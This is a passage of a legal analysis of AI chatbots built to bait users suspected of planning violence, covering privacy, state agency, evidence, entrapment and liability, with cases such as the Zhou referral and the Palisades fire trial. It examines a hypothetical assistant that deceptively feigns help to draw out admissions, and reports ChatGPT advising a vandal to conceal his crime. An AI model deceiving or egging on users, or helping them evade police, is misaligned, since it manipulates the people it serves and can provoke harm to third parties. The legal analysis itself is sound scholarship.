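The leading case on decoys in Scotland, the UK Supreme Court's *Sutherland v Her Majesty's Advocate* (2020), is about privacy. In January 2018 Mark Sutherland contacted a profile on Grindr, a dating app for men. The profile had a photograph of a boy of about 13, but an adult volunteer with a group called Groom Resisters Scotland ran it. According to the judgment, the decoy said early on that he was 13, and all the sexual messages came from Sutherland. When he arrived for a meeting, members of the group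 confronted him, broadcast the confrontation live on Facebook and called the police. A court convicted him of three attempted offences and sentenced him to three consecutive 12-month terms.

Sutherland argued that using the messages as evidence violated his right to respect for private life and correspondence under Article 8 of the European Convention. The High Court of Justiciary, Scotland's highest criminal court, rejected this argument. It reasoned that the decoy had acted on his own initiative, so the state had not interfered with Sutherland's correspondence. It also reasoned that Sutherland could not reasonably expect privacy in messages to someone he had no longstanding relationship with.

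The UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed his appeal for similar reasons. It also held that children's interests have priority over any interest a paedophile could have in being allowed to commit crimes, according to Police Professional's *Paedophile hunter groups do not violate human rights, Supreme Court rules* (2020).

Sutherland did not claim entrapment, so the ruling leaves open what a Scottish court should do if a private decoy pressures someone into an offence. *TL* deals with that question in England, but the trial judge was also concerned about privacy, which the Court of Appeal said little about. After these cases, prosecutors can fairly safely use evidence from a restrained decoy, but they have much less guidance about an aggressive one.

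Even the privacy ruling may not extend to a chatbot. Sutherland was sending sexual messages to a stranger he believed was a child, whereas the angry user might have confided in his assistant for months, and his request for an address might be innocent. But a provider can weaken a user's expectation of privacy by publishing a policy that its staff may read dangerous conversations and report them.

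The Supreme Court distinguished Sutherland's case from one in which a public authority prompts a private person to gather evidence. That distinction also matters in entrapment law, and a company that works closely with police may not count as purely private.

### When a company becomes a state agent

A state agent is a private person or company whose conduct the law treats as the state's. American courts often have to decide whether a technology company that searched a customer's files was a state agent, because the Fourth Amendment restricts only government searches.

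US federal law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit organisation, if they become aware of it, but does not require them to look for it. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), decided by the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, AOL's automated filter had found that one of four images attached to an email from Walter Ackerman matched a known illegal image. AOL sent the email to the center, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four attachments.

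The court held that the center was a governmental entity or, failing that, a government agent. By opening the email, the analyst had searched more than AOL's filter had. Neil Gorsuch, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion. To decide agency, he considered whether the government knew of and accepted the conduct, and whether the private party meant to help law enforcement or only to pursue its own ends. The center could be an agent even though it had its own ends, since paid agents also work for their own benefit. But the court treated AOL's automated scan as a private search, so a duty to report does not automatically make a provider an agent.

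*Ackerman* is about searches, so it does not decide when a company's bait counts as the government's. A court might apply its reasoning to entrapment, but the Second Circuit's phrase "orders and direction" suggests that entrapment requires closer government control.

A police request to bait a particular user would be strong evidence that the company was acting as a police agent. Police direction would be stronger still, for example if a detective chose the questions or told the company to keep going after the user hesitated. A contract would show what the police wanted and how much control they had. Payment would help prove the arrangement but is not essential, since the informer in *Sherman* was unpaid.

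Sharing a purpose with the police is probably not enough by itself to make a private company their agent. In *TL*, Predator Hunters wanted to catch the same people as the police, and the police used its evidence, but the trial judge found nothing to suggest that it was acting as their agent. A company that wants to keep criminals off its service has an interest of its own, even if its work also helps the police.

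### Three ways to organise the bait

If police run the bot themselves, as a department does when it deploys an Overwatch persona, the bot's messages count as the state's. The tests for police stings then apply in full, and officers could not avoid them by arguing that a vendor designed the persona or that software generated the words.

If a company baits users because police ask it to, a court would probably treat the company as a state agent. An American defendant would still have to meet the other requirements of the entrapment defence, and an English court would apply *Looseley* rather than the higher threshold for private misconduct. Timing could matter if the company had already baited the angry user for a week before a detective asked it to continue. Only the later messages would clearly come from a state agent, but the earlier ones might have created his readiness to offend, as in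 *Jacobson*.

If a company baits users on its own initiative and then reports them to the authorities, the law generally treats its conduct as private. That conduct does not become state conduct just because police accept the report. The user would have no entrapment defence in the United States, and in England he would need to show gross misconduct by the company. Whether he or his victim could sue the company is a separate question.

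Real arrangements may fall between the last two. Suppose police tell a company that its referrals are too vague, without mentioning any user, and the company changes its bait so that users describe their plans in more detail. The police know about the practice and benefit from it, and the company means to help them. This arrangement might satisfy the test in *Ackerman*, but it would not clearly amount to orders and direction. A court could treat the company as a government agent for one purpose and as a private party for the other.

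The private-party rule also gives police a reason to keep their arrangements with companies informal, since they may get more usable evidence from a company that baits people unasked than from one they instruct. Courts could reduce that incentive by examining the whole relationship, including repeated police feedback on the company's referrals, rather than only checking whether police made a request about one defendant.

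### Referral and the Darren Zhou case

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, already reports some users to the police. According to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report on one such case, the company separately reviews conversations that suggest a plan to seriously harm someone else. The company says on its website that it may refer a case to law enforcement if its reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of the same case, adds that OpenAI does not refer users for threats of self-harm.

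Huxiu explains that US law permits providers to disclose user data voluntarily in an emergency. Reporting child abuse material, by contrast, is mandatory. Because OpenAI can choose whether to report a threat, it is harder to argue that the government compels its referrals.

The Zhou case closely resembles the running example. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst at Goldman Sachs in Florida, began writing to ChatGPT about his former girlfriend after she left him in March 2026. Huxiu reports that he soon described waiting in her gym's car park with flowers and shooting her and then himself if she refused to take him back. He also claimed to have bought guns, though his lawyer later said he owned none.

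OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversations, and human reviewers examined them. The company then alerted the FBI, which passed the information to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in May. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that the messages covered about two months. Detectives compared them with harassing anonymous messages that the woman had saved and found details that pointed to Zhou, so the chats were not the only evidence against him.

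Police arrested Zhou that month. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill or injure, and unlawful use of a two-way communication device. The judge withheld a formal finding of guilt and sentenced him to eight years of probation, including two with a GPS ankle monitor.

The public accounts describe detection, human review and referral. They contain no evidence that OpenAI baited Zhou or that police asked the company to question him. A hidden instruction to bait users would also be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which commits the company to being open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour.

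However, a deputy who reviewed the file said that it contained Zhou's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, according to iFeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), relaying USA Today. The file therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT discouraged him, agreed with him or asked him questions. The missing replies are not evidence of baiting, but the file alone could not rule out encouragement, deliberate or accidental.

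A gap like this would be much more serious in a system that did bait users. In his first message, the angry user asks only for an address, which gives reviewers no imminent threat to report. If the assistant then asks what he is going to do when he finds her and he describes an attack, the company's own question has helped produce the grounds for the referral. A file containing only his side of the conversation would make the threat look unprompted.

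## What a baited conversation proves in court

Chatbot conversations are already used as evidence in court. The Washington Post found 12 cases over two years that cited them, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026). The true number may be higher, because police and litigants do not have to present everything they obtain. As far as public accounts show, none of these conversations were baited. These cases show how a chat log gets from a server to a jury, but baiting would complicate almost every stage of that process.

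### How police get the conversation

The easiest place for police to get a conversation is the user's phone. Ryan Schaefer, a student in Missouri, damaged 17 parked cars, then spent about an hour telling ChatGPT what he had done and asking whether police could trace it to him. Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) reports that police found the conversation after he handed over his iPhone and password. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage and received five years of probation. Americans can generally refuse such a search unless police have a warrant, but a defence lawyer told the Post that most people consent.

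Police can also request user data from the provider. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. A provider may also report a user without being asked, as OpenAI did with Darren Zhou. Users cannot count on legal confidentiality either. Slashdot describes a financial executive under investigation for fraud who had asked the chatbot Claude about defence strategies. The judge refused to protect the conversations because Claude is not a lawyer and the executive's lawyers had not asked him to consult it.

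A phone shows both sides of a conversation but not the instructions behind the assistant's replies. If the angry user had been talking to the Active Honeypot Guardrail, the labels on his messages, the passages the filter removed and the judge model's verdicts would be on the provider's servers. A prosecutor who had only the phone might not know that the assistant had been baiting the user.

Police summaries can also leave out the assistant's role. Officers first described ChatGPT's replies to Schaefer as "tips about the potential outcome of getting caught". In the 30-page log, ChatGPT advised him to tell nobody, stay away from the scene and not explain himself if police knocked. The omission did not affect his guilt, because he had already damaged the cars, but it would matter much more if the replies had been bait.

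### Proving that the log is genuine

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, prosecutors need only enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what they say it is. A written certificate about the provider's system is often enough. But authenticity is much easier to establish than reliability, according to Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) notes that a certificate for computer output does not guarantee that the output is reliable. The certificate can show that a log came from the provider's system, but not that the system judged the user correctly.

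A genuine log also doesn't prove who typed the messages. In *TL*, the defendant blamed his girlfriend for messages sent from his phone, and anyone who shares a chatbot account could make a similar argument.

Screenshots are easier to fake than a provider's records, but a defendant needs more than that general point to challenge them. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. Under a working draft of a new Rule 901(c), anyone who alleges an AI fabrication would similarly have to produce evidence of it first. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic.

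The committee has not approved that draft. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists some of the warning signs the committee's reporter has proposed, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and a missing original file. By those criteria, police would do better to get a chat from the provider than to photograph a screen.

### What the jury may use it for

The hearsay rule does not stop prosecutors from using a defendant's own words against him. Courts normally admit the assistant's replies as context. If prosecutors introduce only the defendant's messages, Rule 106 lets the defence require that jurors also see, at the same time, any other parts of the conversation they should in fairness consider.

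A judge can also limit what a chat log may prove. Prosecutors accuse Jonathan Rinderknecht of starting a brush fire on 1 January 2025 that smouldered underground and became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, which killed 12 people. Investigators reviewed more than 8,000 of his interactions with ChatGPT, and the lead agent said Rinderknecht used it as a "diary". Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind* that Judge Anne Hwang told jurors they could use the chats only to assess his motive, state of mind or intent, and not as evidence of the arson itself.

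Some of Rinderknecht's prompts resembled the running example, though the angry user in that example gives no reason for wanting an address. The agent testified that Rinderknecht had asked for the home address of DoorDash's chief executive, said he was going to kill the man, and asked about security cameras and children. But the agent dated these prompts to the summer of 2025, months after the fire, so they are weak evidence of his intent on New Year's Day. ChatGPT also does not seem to have encouraged his darker ideas. When he asked for pictures of a burning city, it replied that they were too violent and he cursed at it, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026).

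*10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty* (Ding and Weber, 2026) reports that the jury deadlocked in June 2026, with ten jurors for acquittal. The court later moved the retrial from October to early November (*Retrial for Man Accused of Igniting Palisades Fire Moves to November*, 2026). The vote doesn't reveal what jurors made of the chats, but a very large record of the defendant's anger did not persuade most of them that he had lit the fire.

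### Proposed Rule 707 and the classifier's verdict

Prosecutors might also want to show the jury the baiting system's assessment of the user, such as a score for malicious intent or an evidence report like the one HoneyTrap's Forensic Tracker produces. This assessment is closer to an expert's opinion than to a record of a conversation.

The latest draft of proposed Rule 707 applies when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert witness, and the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output is helpful, rests on sufficient data and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. That would ordinarily require an expert who could explain the system.

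The rule would therefore probably cover the score but not the transcript, which is offered to show what the user wrote. Having an employee read the score aloud would not avoid the rule, because the draft note extends it to witnesses who run a program without knowing how reliable it is. Under the note, it also matters whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case. A guardrail that its makers have tested only on jailbreaks would do badly on that point.

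The rule is not in force and may never be. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish an earlier version for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. In May 2026 it decided not to advance the proposal until it had consulted technology experts. The redraft would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest date for any version more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project. For now, Rule 702 governs experts who rely on a score. The standard for a score offered without an expert is less clear, though a judge can still exclude it as unfairly prejudicial.

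### If the court finds inducement

In the United States, a successful entrapment defence leads to acquittal. The jury normally reads the chat before deciding. Prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime, which they failed to do in *Jacobson*. Claiming entrapment is risky because it makes the defendant's past relevant. An angry user who claimed it could expect prosecutors to ask how he had treated earlier partners.

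In England the usual remedy for entrapment is a stay, so there is no trial. Section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 also lets a judge exclude prosecution evidence if admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair. The judges in *Looseley* preferred a stay when the complaint is that the defendant should not be on trial at all; section 78 is better suited to a complaint about particular evidence. If a judge excluded everything the angry user wrote after the first bait, prosecutors could still use his opening message and anything police found independently.

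*R v Smurthwaite* (1994) lists factors for judges to consider under section 78, including how active the undercover officer was, how reliable the record is, and whether the officer used the disguise to ask questions that required a formal caution. A chat log should be a reliable record. But if police already suspect the user of an offence, questions from a police-run AI assistant may look like an interview without a caution. American law is more relaxed, and *Illinois v. Perkins* (1990) allows undercover officers to question a suspect without the usual warnings, at least before prosecutors have charged him with the crime the officers are asking about.

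The European Court of Human Rights requires national courts to exclude all evidence that police obtained by incitement, or to use a procedure with similar consequences. In *Furcht v. Germany* (2014), it held that German courts had not done enough by reducing the sentence of a man whom undercover officers had incited to deal in drugs.

Australia has no entrapment defence either. In *Ridgeway v The Queen* (1995), police had helped bring heroin into the country illegally, and prosecutors charged Ridgeway with possessing the illegal import. The High Court overturned his conviction, holding that judges can exclude evidence on public policy grounds when police obtain it through serious misconduct. Parliament responded in 1996 with a law that lets officers break certain laws in authorised "controlled operations". Under the current federal scheme, whoever authorises an operation must be satisfied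 that it is unlikely to induce a crime that the target would not otherwise have intended.

Section 138 of Australia's Evidence Act 1995 also excludes improperly obtained evidence unless the reasons for admitting it outweigh the reasons against. Hinting at help with an address is probably not a crime, so the angry user would have to argue that the bait was improper. Ridgeway had a stronger complaint because the police had broken the law.

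Most of these remedies are unavailable or hard to get when a company baits users on its own initiative, so the defence must concentrate on what the conversation proves.

### What following a bait shows

Racovsky (2026) reports in *ChatGPT como testigo* that experts warn chat histories reveal thought and intention with unprecedented clarity. That may be true of someone who uses a chatbot as a diary, but it is less true of someone answering bait, because the assistant has steered them toward a particular kind of answer.

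Someone who follows a bait may have had a plan all along or formed one while replying. He may also be curious about what the assistant will say, writing a story, testing its safety rules or venting in distress, and his words can look much the same in each case. Even without bait, a message can have several explanations. According to TechSpot (2026), Rinderknecht asked in one prompt whether he could be held responsible for a fire that his fallen cigarette had caused. Someone might ask that to prepare an excuse for a crime, or because he is innocent and fears blame.

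American courts have had to separate fantasy from intent before. In *United States v. Valle* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the acquittal of a New York police officer on a charge of conspiring to kidnap women. He and people he met online had discussed kidnapping, killing and eating women he knew. The dates they discussed passed without any kidnapping, and the judges found the evidence about as consistent with fantasy as with a real plan.

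One way to judge what a reply is worth is to compare how often two groups of people would give it:

strength of the reply = share of people with a prior plan who would give it / share of people without one who would give it

Suppose a neutral question leads 60% of people with a plan to stalk someone, and 3% of people without one, to write that they will wait outside her door. People with a plan are 20 times as likely to give that reply, so its strength as evidence is 20. Now suppose a sympathetic, persistent bait gets the same reply from 80% of the first group and 16% of the second. The strength falls to 5. These figures are invented, but they show how a bait that catches more people with a plan can produce weaker evidence, because it increases the reply rate proportionally more among people without one. Even when the evidence is strong, most people who give the reply may be innocent, because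 few people have such plans.

### The angry user's messages, line by line

His first message is the cleanest evidence because it came before any bait, but it shows only that he was angry and looking for her.

The assistant then hints that it might help and asks what he is going to do when he finds her. Suppose he answers, "I'll wait outside her door until she talks to me." Prosecutors would quote this line first, and it describes conduct that could form part of stalking. But the assistant had asked him for a plan, so he may have invented one on the spot. His answer is fair evidence of what he was thinking as he typed it, but much weaker evidence of what he was thinking a minute earlier.

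If he next writes, "I don't know, maybe I should leave it," the defence will argue that he had no settled plan. Suppose the assistant then remarks that she owes him an explanation, and he replies, "You're right, I'm going tonight." This is his most specific message, but it is the least reliable guide to his earlier intentions. By saying "You're right," he even credits the assistant with the idea.

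A detail that the bait could not have suggested would be stronger evidence. If he mentions that he followed her home from work last Tuesday, police can check camera footage and ask her about it, much as detectives checked Zhou's chats against other evidence. Without such support, a threat to go to her home tonight looks more like venting if he then stays in.

### If the help was fake

If the angry user stays at home, the conversation alone is probably not a crime. An attempt requires intent and some conduct toward the offence. The Model Penal Code requires a "substantial step" that strongly supports the inference of criminal purpose, and its examples include searching for or lying in wait for the intended victim. A prosecutor could argue that asking for her address was the start of a search, but would still have to prove the user's purpose in asking.

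English law requires an attempt to include an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and a request for an address almost certainly isn't. Prosecutors also cannot charge someone with attempting the basic stalking offence, because the law of attempt covers only offences that the Crown Court can try. It does cover a more serious stalking offence, which involves fear of violence or serious distress.

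If a chatbot's false answer sends a user to the wrong building and he waits there for his intended victim, he may still be guilty of an attempt, even though he cannot reach her. Courts generally judge an attempt by the facts as the defendant believed them to be. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who thought he was handling illegal drugs when the package contained harmless vegetable matter. On the same principle, courts convict people who try to meet children who do not exist. It should make little difference whether an officer or an Overwatch AI persona writes the child's messages.

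Fake help leaves investigators with less to check. In a Sydney case, police allege that ChatGPT helped a man write code for a breach of court data and gave him "coaching" (Information Age, *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach*, 2026). Investigators can compare code from a chat with code from a breach. If the assistant gave the user nothing that works, the user's own messages may be their only evidence.

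Solicitation means asking another person to commit a crime, and software is not a person. The angry user knows he is talking to software, so a request that the assistant hurt his former partner would be hard to prosecute as solicitation. Someone who asked the same of an Overwatch persona might be guilty of an attempt, because he would think he was asking a human being.

In *Sears v. United States* (1965), a federal appeals court held that nobody can conspire with a government informer who secretly means to frustrate the plan, because conspiracy requires a genuine agreement between at least two people. A baiting assistant doesn't genuinely agree, and it isn't a person either. Some American states convict on one person's genuine agreement even if the other is pretending, but their laws generally refer to another person, as does English law. England also has no offence of attempted conspiracy,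 so a user who mistook the bot for a human accomplice could not be convicted of trying to conspire with it.

These gaps matter less when an assistant can act for its user. If the angry user told an AI agent to send threats to his former partner, prosecutors could treat the agent as his tool and charge him as the sender.

### What the defence would need to see

Much of the evidence about a bait is in the provider's hands. A defence lawyer would need

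- the complete conversation with timestamps, including deleted or regenerated replies and anything the assistant remembered from earlier chats;
- the system prompt, which is the hidden set of instructions that the assistant received, and any separate instructions for the bait;
- the exact version and settings of every model involved, including the filter and the judge;
- the classifier's score for each message, the threshold for baiting and the known rate of false alarms;
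- figures on how other users responded to the same bait, and how many of them went on to do anything;
- the results of repeated runs, in which an independent expert sends the user's messages to the same system many times;
- and any contact between the provider and the police about the bait.

Repeated runs are useful because an assistant may answer the same message differently each time. If it urged the user on in 40 runs out of 100, the provider could hardly call the encouragement a rare result. But an expert can rerun only the software, so the runs can't show what the user would have written if the assistant had refused. Data on other users may give a rough idea.

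Such runs will be impossible if the provider has retired the model by the time of the trial, so the defence should ask early for it to be preserved. The draft note to Rule 707 covers part of this problem. Under it, courts would consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

American prosecutors must disclose evidence they or their investigators hold that favours the defence, but that duty does not normally cover a private company's files. The defence would need a subpoena that identifies the material fairly precisely, which is difficult if nobody outside the company knows the bait exists. The company may claim trade secret protection, and privacy law may stop it from releasing other users' messages.

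In *Edwards and Lewis v. the United Kingdom* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered trials in which English judges had rejected entrapment claims after privately seeing material withheld from the defence. It found the trials unfair because the defendants could not answer evidence that might have decided the issue. A judge who read a baiting system's instructions in private and then ruled them harmless would risk making the same mistake.

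## Who is liable if the baited user goes on to cause harm

Suppose the angry user responds to the bait by writing that he will wait outside his former partner's door. The system treats this as evidence of malicious intent and ends the conversation. Two days later a mutual friend tells him where she lives, and he goes there and attacks her. He has committed a crime and owes her damages, but he may have little money. The provider has much more money, and it encouraged him, learned of his plan and told nobody.

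The state could prosecute or sue the provider, the user could sue it for baiting him, and the victim almost certainly would sue. No court appears to have ruled on harm that followed deliberate baiting by an AI system. The nearest precedents concern human decoys, a televised sting, and chatbots that allegedly encouraged violence though no one intended them to.

### The feigned accomplice

A feigned accomplice is someone who joins a crime only to expose it. A well-known American example is *Wilson v. People* (1939), decided by the Colorado Supreme Court in an opinion by Justice Bock. Wilson, the son of a deputy district attorney, was drinking with a man named Pierce when his wristwatch disappeared. He accused Pierce, who denied taking it but talked about burglaries he had committed. Later that night they went to a drugstore, and Wilson lifted Pierce through the window above the door. Wilson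 then ran to his father's office, phoned the police and returned to take the bottles of liquor that Pierce handed out. When Pierce escaped, Wilson led the officers to his room. He told them he had wanted to get even over the watch and catch Pierce in the act.

The trial judge told jurors that anyone who tries to detect a crime must not assist it, and they convicted Wilson of aiding the burglary and theft. The Colorado Supreme Court ordered a new trial because Wilson was guilty only if he shared Pierce's criminal intent, and the judge's instruction had kept the jury from deciding whether he did.

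A provider could make the same argument, and its position is better in one respect. Wilson wanted the break-in to happen so that the police would find Pierce inside, but the provider wanted only an admission. Colorado's later complicity statute, quoted in *Colorado Law Concerning Accomplices and Complicity* (1989), requires an "intent to promote or facilitate" the offence.

But Wilson called the police while Pierce was still in the store. A provider that ends the chat and tells nobody has done nothing to stop the attack, so a jury may doubt that it was trying to catch anyone. The provider would need evidence of its purpose, since the Supreme Court of California found that a trial judge should not have told jurors about feigned accomplices when nothing suggested that the witness had been pretending. Bock also accepted that for some offences any assistance might be enough. Crimes of recklessness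 are a particular risk for a provider because they do not require anyone to want the harm.

### Encouragement under English and German law

In England, encouraging a crime can be an offence even if the crime never happens. The Serious Crime Act 2007 covers anyone who does something capable of encouraging or assisting an offence, in three situations:

- under section 44, the person intends to encourage or assist the offence, and merely foreseeing that effect is not enough;
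- under section 45, the person believes that someone will commit the offence and that the act will encourage or assist it;
- under section 46, the person believes that someone will commit one or more of several offences, without knowing which, and that the act will encourage or assist at least one of them.

Section 44 probably does not cover a provider that wanted only an admission. The other two sections pose a greater risk to such a provider because they require a belief that the user will commit a crime rather than a desire for it. Even so, a provider that expects one baited user in a thousand to attack someone does not believe that any particular user will.

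Prosecutors might try to get around this by treating the whole deployment as a single act, since the Act defines an "act" to include a course of conduct. The provider could then be liable if its own figures predicted several attacks by baited users and it believed the bait would encourage them. English courts have not settled whether the Act applies this way to software.

Section 50 gives a defence to defendants who prove that they acted reasonably in the circumstances they knew of or reasonably believed in. The court considers the seriousness of the expected offence and any purpose or authority the defendant claims. A private provider has a respectable purpose but no police authority, so its defence would depend heavily on what it did with the user's answer. Prompt referral would help the defence, while baiting the user again after he hesitated would weaken it.

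German law reaches a similar result for the *agent provocateur*. Under section 26 of the German Criminal Code, an instigator is liable only if he intends another person both to decide to commit a crime and to complete it. Someone who wants the target caught at the attempt stage lacks the second intention. Many German lawyers also excuse an agent who lets the target legally complete the offence but prevents lasting harm, as when police seize drugs immediately after a sale.

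This exemption suits an agent who controls what happens. German law treats people as intending a result if they recognise that it may happen and accept it. A detective in the next room can reasonably trust that an attack will fail, but a provider that has closed the chat doesn't know where the user is. Its staff may have had the necessary intent if they saw that he might attack her and accepted that, but they were at most negligent if they seriously trusted that he would not. They also can't be liable for instigating the crime if he was already determined to commit it, although encouraging him may still count as assistance.

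### Whose intention counts when a model wrote the words

After reviewing the chats of the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." Since ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would have to find the state of mind required for a murder charge among the people who built or ran the system.

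MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, proposes that a company should be liable for its chatbot's advice whenever a human who gave the same advice would be. The proposal works well for bad medical or legal advice, because a court can compare the advice with a professional standard. It is harder to apply to encouragement. A worried friend, an undercover officer and an accomplice might all ask the angry user what he is going to do when he finds her, and they would differ only in their purposes. MacCarthy quotes the campaigner Ava Smithing, who wants to regulate the people "deciding what that fake person can or cannot say". When a chatbot asks the question, the purposes that matter are those people's.

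The people who might be liable are easier to identify in a baiting system than in an ordinary assistant, because someone wrote the bait model's instructions, chose its training examples, set the threshold for using it and approved its release. An American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. English law has traditionally required a guilty person senior enough to count as the company's directing mind, although Parliament relaxed this rule for economic crimes in 2023. German criminal law punishes only individuals, though the authorities can fine companies.

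Liability is harder to prove if the model goes beyond its instructions. The designers may have wanted neutral-sounding questions, but the model learned to tell users their anger was justified. Prosecutors would then need evidence that someone noticed and let it continue.

### The television sting that ended in a suicide

A baited user may also be a victim. Judge Denny Chin's ruling in *Conradt v. NBC Universal* (2008) concerned the American television programme *To Catch a Predator*. NBC worked with local police and Perverted Justice, a private group, and decoys posed online as teenagers. Hidden cameras filmed the men who came to meet them, who instead met the presenter, Chris Hansen, and police arrested the men outside. 24 men came to a house in Murphy, Texas, over four days in November 2006. The local district attorney later found that he could not prosecute any of them.

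Louis Conradt, a 56-year-old assistant district attorney from a neighbouring county, had exchanged messages with a decoy posing as a 13-year-old boy but had not come to the house. According to his sister's lawsuit, Hansen asked the police for a favour, saying, "If he won't come to us, we'll go to him." A detective worked through the night on warrants, and the judge who signed the search warrant later said he would have refused if he had known about the programme's role.

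More than a dozen officers, including a SWAT team, and about ten of the programme's cast and crew gathered at Conradt's home. When officers entered, he told them he wasn't going to hurt anyone, then shot himself. An officer reportedly told a producer, "That'll make good TV."

His sister sued for more than $100 million. NBC argued that it had no duty to prevent a suicide and that suicide breaks the chain of causation. Chin had to assume that her allegations were true, and he let two claims proceed:

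- Intentional infliction of emotional distress. A jury could find that NBC had abused its power over a man it should have known was vulnerable, and had acted beyond all bounds of decency.
- Violation of Conradt's civil rights. A jury could find that the search was unreasonable and that NBC and the police had created or increased the risk of suicide. This claim requires state action, and for the purposes of its motion NBC did not dispute that the officers' conduct counted as its own.

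Chin considered the suicide foreseeable because Conradt had probably seen the cameras and armed officers outside and could imagine his public ruin. He dismissed the negligence claim because the sister had described intentional or reckless conduct rather than carelessness. Her own claim for emotional distress failed because NBC had directed its conduct at her brother. The parties settled later that year, so no jury decided whether her account was true.

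The surviving claims depended mainly on how NBC and the police staged the arrest, not on the decoy's messages. A provider that quietly refers a user to the police is much safer legally than one that exposes him publicly. But if its records show that he was suicidal, continuing to bait him could itself look outrageous. The civil-rights claim would normally require the provider to have worked so closely with the police that the law treats its conduct as the state's.

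If the angry user lives and goes to prison, he will find it much harder to recover damages for his punishment. In *Henderson v Dorset Healthcare* (2020), a woman killed her mother during a psychotic episode after a health trust failed to respond properly to her relapse. The trust admitted negligence, but the UK Supreme Court rejected her claim because it arose from her own crime.

### The victim's claim in negligence

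The ruling in *Conradt* offers little help to the former partner, because the provider baited the user, not her. She would more naturally sue for negligence, which requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and an injury caused by the breach.

People generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence, but the California Supreme Court recognized an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman, and nobody warned her before he killed her. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. An AI provider can argue that this duty doesn't apply to it because it is not a therapist.

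A provider that baits a user does more than fail to warn, and courts more readily find a duty when someone's own conduct created the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station offered prizes to the first listeners who reached a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced after him, and one forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court held the station liable, even though a listener had caused the crash, because the station had encouraged the race and could foresee the danger.

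In another case, *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), an information broker sold a man the workplace address of Amy Boyer, whom he was stalking, and he killed her there. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that brokers owe reasonable care to the people whose details they sell, because stalking is a foreseeable result. The baiting assistant in the running example sold nothing and revealed no address, so it contributed less than the broker. But the ruling makes it difficult for a provider to argue that nobody could foresee an angry man using a woman's address to harm her.

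English courts are similarly more cautious about imposing liability for failures to protect. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a man killed his former partner after police mishandled her emergency call, and the UK Supreme Court held that the police owed her no duty in negligence. The judges accepted that the result can differ when the defendant created the danger.

The user's free choice to commit the crime could also defeat the victim's claim. A deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation, but the American *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, makes an exception if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. This exception could apply to baiting a suspected stalker, because the danger of encouraging him is that he will stalk or attack someone. The victim would still have to prove that the bait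 contributed to the attack, which would require evidence that encouragement changes what people do.

### Product liability, section 230 and free speech

Product liability lets an injured person sue over a dangerous design, usually even if that person was a bystander. Some American courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, while others weigh the design's risks against its benefits, often considering whether a safer design was available. But courts disagree about whether software that produces text is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims about the design of a chatbot app to proceed.

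Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of someone else's information. It would generally protect a forum if a user posted the former partner's address there. It is a weaker defence for a chatbot, because the provider's own system writes the replies, and weaker still for bait, because the provider built a model to write it.

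Another part of section 230 protects good-faith efforts to restrict access to violent or otherwise objectionable material. A provider could rely on it for the Active Honeypot Guardrail's response filter, which removes usable details, but the bait question does not restrict access to anything.

The First Amendment may provide a better defence. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government generally cannot punish someone for advocating crime unless the words are intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A question about a user's plans seldom meets that test. But the First Amendment gives less protection to someone who intends to help a criminal. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit over a murder manual to proceed after its publisher conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it had intended to assist murderers. A provider that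 baits users would argue that it intended only to appear to assist them.

### The suits against OpenAI

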